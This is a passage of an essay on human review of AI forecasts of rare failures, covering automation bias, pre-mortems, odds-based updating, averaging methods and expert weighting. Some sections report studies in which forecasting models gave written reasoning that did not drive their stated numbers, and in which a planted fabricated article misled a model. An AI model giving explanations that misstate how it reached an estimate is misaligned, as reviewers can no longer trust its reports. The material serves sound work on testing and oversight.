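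The language model also adjusted too little for the costs of different mistakes. In some tests, running out of stock cost much more than having some left over, so a good player would keep more stock. As the ideal chance of having enough stock rose from 50% to 95%, the share of rounds that ended with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the language model alone.

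When delivery times were predictable, it worked best to have the language model estimate demand and the formula calculate the order. Someone assessing a rare harm could likewise have the language model estimate how a new fact changes the probability, then use a separate calculation to choose precautions. This is an inference from inventory control, where the model had far more data than it would have about an unprecedented failure.

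In another test, the language model had to handle a known exception. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route. Google's TimesFM produced the baseline forecast, and a language-model agent could then look up holidays and past sales and change the forecast for particular dates.

For the Spring Festival holiday in February 2026, the average error was 857 for the baseline and 102 for the adjusted forecast. Prophet, a standard method that included holiday information, had an error of 507. The baseline continued the pre-holiday level of sales, while the agent used the pattern from earlier festivals, making one adjustment for the days just before the holiday and another for the holiday itself.

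The result shows how much an adjustment can help when the baseline misses an obvious event and the record contains a close comparison. But it covers one holiday on one route, and the researchers work for the travel company Trip.com. An annual holiday is also much easier to adjust for than a failure with no precedent.

Xu and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy stayed the same or improved when the language model was removed from several forecasting systems. A system that adjusts a baseline should therefore be tested the same way as a human reviewer, by comparing its forecast with the unadjusted one on every case.

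An explanation for an adjustment can't replace that test. Xu and colleagues note that written reasoning may be coherent and still not support its conclusion. A reviewer can check whether the cited evidence justifies the size of the adjustment, as with the inexperienced technician.

### What would count as evidence below 5%

None of these studies measured whether people improve AI estimates below 5%. Melissa was a rare event, but one storm isn't enough to measure a forecaster's skill. We can only infer whether people improve estimates of rare harms from the work on sales, bail, child welfare, COVID-19, replication and inventory.

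A direct test would compare the original and adjusted estimates for every case, including those the reviewer left unchanged. Suppose an AI gives a 1% probability to each of a large set of independent events. A reviewer raises a tenth of the estimates to 5.5% and lowers the others to 0.5%, which keeps the average at 1%. If the reviewer's estimates are correct, their expected advantage in logarithmic score is about 0.0064 per event. The test would need about 470 events for the expected evidence to favour the reviewer by 20 to 1, and only about five of those events would occur.

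An organisation with hundreds of similar machines could run such a test, but the engineer with one machine could not. Testing smaller probabilities would take more cases. If the AI's estimate were 0.1% and the reviewer's changes were also ten times smaller, the test would need nearly 5,000 events.

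## Organising human review of an estimate

Even without a test of whether a reviewer improves estimates for run 201, the engineer can arrange the review to avoid known mistakes and leave a record for others to check. Suppose an AI system has put the risk at 1 in 202, the figure Laplace's rule gives after 200 clean runs.

### Estimate before looking

The reviewer should write down a probability before seeing the model's. Someone who has already read "1 in 202" may look for reasons to think it is about right, in which case their estimate is no longer independent of the model's.

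Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, and experience only partly protects against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The study didn't test whether making their own estimate before seeing the suggestion would have helped.

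*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support for that. In its method, a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person settles the decision only if they disagree. Across several real datasets, this was more accurate than a majority vote among people and took less human work. To use it with probabilities, an organisation has to define disagreement, for example as a difference of more than a factor of five.

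### Check the question and the data

The reviewer should next check the event definition, the reference class and the data, since a mistake in any of them can make later refinements useless. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes an agent that gave a 15% chance of "yes" on a question about a US attack on Venezuela. Most of the agent's reasons, such as too few troops for a full-scale invasion, applied only to a major attack, but a drone strike on an empty dock was enough for a "yes". An estimate for run 201 could go wrong in the same way if it covers only explosions while "serious failure" includes any shutdown of more than an hour.

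Checking the data includes opening the documents behind the estimate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) added one fabricated, misleading article to the material for each of 489 questions. A small forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions. A reviewer who opened the cited article might have caught the fabrication.

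### Ask what would make the past a poor guide

In a pre-mortem, the reviewer imagines that run 201 has failed and writes down the most likely reasons. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared FutureSearch's best forecasting system with three less accurate agents, each running on a single model. A language model ranked ten features of each written rationale by prominence. Analysis of how the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three in 38% of the best system's rationales and in 4–10% of the others'. But the best system had to write its rationales to a set structure, which may explain some of the gap.

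One of their cases shows what a pre-mortem might catch. An agent gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling bill by the end of 2025. The house had repeatedly scheduled the bill that year without voting on it. But Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed, and the house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. In a second run, the agent found the summit but still gave only 35%.

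A recent trend can mislead as much as an old base rate. In an example from FutureSearch, Argentina's peso had moved 6.5% in five days, and an agent gave an 85% chance that it would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year. The agent covered the coming midterm election in one bullet point of its rationale, and the peso recovered after the election.

For run 201, the obvious candidate is the component swap after run 150. If the reviewer thinks the swap may have made this effectively a different machine, that possibility should get its own forecast and weight, as in the regime mixtures for epidemics.

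### State the evidence and its strength

A reviewer who finds something new should write down the fact, and how much more common it is before failures than before clean runs, before touching the estimate. Suppose the reviewer inspects the machine and finds that the new component vibrates. The older version vibrated like this before 6 of its 12 failures, but before only 2.5% of its clean runs. The vibration is therefore 20 times likelier if a failure is coming. The model's 1 in 202 is odds of 1 to 201, so the new odds are

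20 × 1/201 = 20/201

which is a probability of 20/221, or about 9%.

The 9% is uncertain partly because only 12 failures are on record. The true share preceded by vibration could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%, which puts the result between 4% and 14%. The starting risk matters even more. If it is 1 in 2,700, the same vibration raises it to only about 0.7%.

The reviewer can also count evidence twice when two facts share a cause. Suppose the reviewer also finds a loose bolt, which on its own would multiply the odds by five. Using both multipliers gives 33%, but if the loose bolt causes the vibration, the right answer may be close to 9%.

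Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built these checks into a forecasting agent. The agent calculates a base probability, discards facts that the base already covers, merges facts with a shared cause, and multiplies the odds. In a test on 37 events, its Brier score was 0.0764 (lower is better), compared with 0.0807 when it added or subtracted percentage points instead and 0.0815 when it weighed the evidence in prose. The test is too small to show which method is best, but there is a good reason to avoid adding points, since five extra points make a 0.5% risk eleven times as large but increase a 50% risk by only a tenth.

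### When the reviewer has only a number

Suppose the reviewer estimates 5% but can't give a reason. An organisation that wants to give this estimate some weight can average it with the model's, which is 1 in 202 (about 0.5%).

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.495% + 5%) / 2 | 2.7% |
| Average of log-odds | odds of √(1/201 × 1/19) | 1.6% |

Plain averaging is correct if one of the two estimates is right and each is equally likely to be. It also prevents an extremely overconfident model from cancelling out a warning. If the model's estimate had been one in a billion, the plain average would still be 2.5%, while averaging the log-odds would give about 1 in 138,000.

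Averaging log-odds suits estimates that are wrong by a multiple, as estimates of small probabilities tend to be. If the truth is 1% and the two estimates are 0.1% and 10%, averaging log-odds gives about 1%, while averaging the probabilities gives about 5%. Averaging log-odds also gives the same result whether the two parties update on new evidence before or after averaging. If they learn of a fact that multiplies the odds by 20, the result is about 17% either way. Averaging the probabilities gives about 35% if they update first and 52% if they average first.

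If the main worry is that the model has missed something, averaging the probabilities is the safer default. If both estimates are noisy attempts at the same quantity, averaging log-odds makes more sense. The organisation should choose a method before seeing the estimates, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Neither method is right if the reviewer started from the model's 1 in 202 and moved to 5% after learning a new fact, because the 5% already includes the model's information and averaging would throw away part of the new evidence.

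### Record the change

The record should contain the model's estimate, the reviewer's first estimate, the new fact, its multiplier and the final figure. It should also cover the cases where the reviewer left the model's estimate unchanged.

Recording each multiplier separately can show which kind of mistake a forecaster makes. Cao and colleagues had a language model compare their agent's adjustments to stock-price forecasts with later events. It judged 73% of the adjustments to be in the right direction and 66% to be about the right size. The agent overstated evidence much more often than it understated it. The percentages are rough because the judge knew what had happened. A human reviewer who also tends to overstate evidence could correct for it by using smaller multipliers.

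The engineer can keep the same record for the reviewer's changes to forecasts of overheating, which should happen about ten times in the next 200 runs.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 estimates, and in 1% of cases the old pattern has broken. The reviewers catch 80% of these breaks but also flag 10% of the other cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern has broken | 80 | 20 |
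| Pattern still holds | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flags, or about 7%, are right. Sound cases are so common that even careful reviewers with a modest error rate raise far more false flags than true ones.

Acting on the flags can still save money. Byun and Wilder use the standard rule that an action is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds its cost as a share of the payoff. If each break would cause a $1 million loss and a $10,000 inspection would prevent it, inspecting every flagged case costs $10.7 million and saves $80 million. Inspections would be worthwhile at up to about $75,000 each. For cases without a flag, the limit is about $2,200. If the only response were a shutdown costing $200,000, acting on every flag would lose money, so it makes sense to start with a cheap check.

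A flag from these reviewers is eight times as likely when the pattern has broken as when it hasn't. If they were equally good at spotting failures in advance, a flag on run 201 would raise the risk from 1 in 202 to about 4%. That may justify an inspection, though failure would still be unlikely.

### Asking several experts

An organisation with more than one expert has to decide how much weight to give each. Roger Cooke's classical model, a method from risk analysis, sets the weights with test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. About 90% of the answers should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles. If 8 of 20 answers fall outside an expert's ranges, the expert gets little or no weight, because a well-calibrated person would miss that many only about 0.04% of the time. Among well-calibrated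 experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. The gain came from narrower ranges, but calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights. That is a drawback for rare harms, where overly narrow ranges are a serious fault.

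The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) focuses more on how experts exchange information. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate and their confidence in that range. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the evidence and the wording, and privately estimate again, without having to agree. The organiser averages the second set of answers.

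In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues (2018) had 76 participants in eight groups use the protocol to forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat individuals' estimates, and discussion improved them further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Neither study tested probabilities as low as 1 in 202, but the engineer could still use parts of both methods by asking three colleagues for private estimates and giving them ten test questions from old maintenance records.

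### Distrust after one visible error

People can also trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't. This happened even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

A badly wrong forecast is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of the worst forecasts that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 made on a set of 1,417 questions. The experts judged most of the 130 high quality and found significant reasoning errors in only 24. When an outcome is surprising, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the forecast was reasonable given what was known at the time.

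Allowing small changes may make people more willing to keep using a model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later study by the same three researchers, found that people chose an imperfect algorithm more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An organisation could let reviewers change an estimate by up to a factor of two without giving a reason, and require them to write down a fact that supports any larger change.

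### Explanations that did not produce the number

Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes a forecast from the same audit that contradicted the agent's analysis. The question was whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million ballots in the primary by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

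A reviewer could have questioned that forecast before election day. A central estimate slightly above the threshold suggests a probability slightly above 50%. Doubts about the ratio widen the range in both directions, so on their own they can't justify a probability of 25%.

Other mismatches between the reasoning and the estimate can't be seen in the text. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the material they gave their forecasting model. In 460 cases, the removal changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs. The measure compared wording, so it could have missed a small but important change. They also made a larger model from the same family answer before any reasoning. This answer matched the model's usual one on 67% of the test questions,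 and reasoning first improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

These were small, specialised models, and larger ones may behave differently, but a reviewer can run the same kind of test on any forecaster. If the explanation for run 201 relies on a report of a cracked pipe, the reviewer can run the forecaster ten times with the report and ten times without it. If the estimates barely differ, the original estimate probably didn't depend on the report.

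### Words in place of numbers

Reviewers should report the estimate as a number, because even a verbal label with a defined range can cover very different probabilities. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10%, so it fits both the 9% based on the vibration and the 1.6% from averaging. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers anything up to 1%, including both 1 in 202 and 1 in 2,700.

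Having a language model choose the words adds another source of error. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) asked nine models to describe simulated predictions with one of seven phrases. GPT-5.4's choices were about 8 percentage points from expert usage on average, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 only slightly. They were worse at describing uncertainty, and mostly chose phrases such as "somewhat certain" however uncertain the prediction was. The lowest probability in the test was 5%, so the study doesn't show how the models would describe 1 in 202.

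### Will supervision still be useful?

The case for less supervision is that AI forecasters are improving quickly while reviewers aren't. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that people often rely on judgement because they have no time for analysis. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, and one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. The author acknowledges that agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections, but adds that people do too. If AI becomes more accurate than its reviewers, the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that human involvement will tend to make its decisions worse.

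Good Judgment replies that it always keeps people involved in its work for clients, where it hasn't found language models equal to its superforecasters, though it describes the sample as small and sells those superforecasters' predictions. A stronger reply is that the AI systems earned their record on questions with short deadlines and plenty of news, so the record is little evidence of how well they can estimate a 1 in 202 risk in one machine. The effect of human involvement may also vary between people, which an average would hide. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports from a pilot study on a prediction market that the value of working with AI depends on a specific, measurable form of human skill.

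Some parts of the review will probably be automated before others. Cao and colleagues' agent already checks for double counting, and a second model could look for contradictions like the one in the New York forecast. A person is harder to replace when the evidence isn't written down, such as a vibration nobody has logged. That advantage would shrink if the engineer fitted a sensor and gave the model its readings.

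If the record of changes shows that a reviewer's adjustments haven't improved a few hundred forecasts of overheating, the organisation should stop the adjustments and spend the time on inspections. It may still want a named person to approve the start of run 201, so that someone is accountable for the decision even if the model supplies the probability.
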